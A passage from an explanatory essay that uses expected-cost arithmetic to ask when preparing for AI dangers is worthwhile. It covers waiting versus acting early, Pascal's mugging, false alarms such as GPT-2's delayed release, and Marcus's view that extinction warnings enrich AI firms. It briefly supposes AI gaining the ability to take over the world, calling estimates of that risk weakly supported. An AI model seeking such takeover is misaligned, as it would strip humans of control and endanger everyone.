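Ng's argument is strongest as a claim about how well early work would succeed. The threshold rises to 5 percent if preparation averts only a fifth of the loss, and to 100 percent if it averts only a hundredth. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for an unknown AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They answer that researchers have already published a lot of useful safety work, and that AI is already in use.

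One could also wait and prepare only if the danger appears. This saves the 10 if the danger never appears, but part of the loss may occur before protection is ready. If that part is a share *g* of the 1,000, and late preparation also costs 10 and prevents the rest, the expected cost of waiting is *p* × (10 + 1,000*g*). Preparing now is better when *p* is above 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000*g*).

| Share of the loss that occurs before protection is ready | Prepare now if the danger is likelier than |
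|---|---|
| None | Never worth preparing early |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| All of it | 1% |

Waiting is sensible when a danger grows slowly and gives clear warning, even if the danger is quite likely. LeCun's belief that AI improves gradually would be a good reason to wait if protection could keep pace. The simulated networks are evidence that protection may not keep pace, at least in cybersecurity.

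### Three objections

If the possible loss is large enough, this arithmetic can seem to justify anything. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises an astronomical reward the next day. However unlikely the man thinks payment is, a big enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Human extinction can have the same effect in arguments about AI. With a loss of 10¹⁵, preparation costing 10 would be worthwhile at a probability as low as one in 100 trillion.

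Nobody can estimate such a tiny probability, and preparing for a disaster might have an equally tiny chance of causing one. The method is useful only where there is evidence for the numbers. Some evidence exists for specific, checkable tasks, where AI seems to overcome about one fifth to one half of claimed limits within six or seven years. If AI has a one in five chance of gaining an ability, and that ability has a one in 20 chance of leading to a serious loss, the probability of the loss is 1 percent, which is within the range that ordinary insurance covers. The record provides no such figure for the ability to take over the world, so estimates of that risk have much weaker support.

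False alarms are also expensive. Someone who prepares for many separate dangers, each with a probability of 1 percent, will find that about 99 in 100 never arrive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of fears of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. People may take the next warning less seriously as a result. If each false alarm costs a further 20 in lost credibility, preparing is worthwhile only when

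1,000*p* > 10 + 20(1 − *p*)

which raises the threshold from 1 to about 3 percent. Marcus thinks the damage goes further. He argues that a decade of talk about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear it as proof that the technology works. If he is right, some warnings increase the danger they describe. This is a good reason to choose warnings carefully, but it doesn't make the dangers any less likely.

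The last objection is that people who predict new abilities have often been wrong too, so a sceptic may fairly discount their warnings. But even if only one in ten of those warnings came true, that would be ten times the 1% chance needed to justify preparation that takes few resources. No prediction of human extinction has come true, but this is weak evidence against the risk, because nobody would be left to record one that had.

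Preparing too late can also do more harm than preparing too early. If keeping up the preparation takes 2 a year, starting five years too early wastes 10, while starting a year too late could mean losing most of the 1,000. Being early can still do harm, however. Hinton's forecast about radiologists reportedly discouraged some young doctors from entering the profession.
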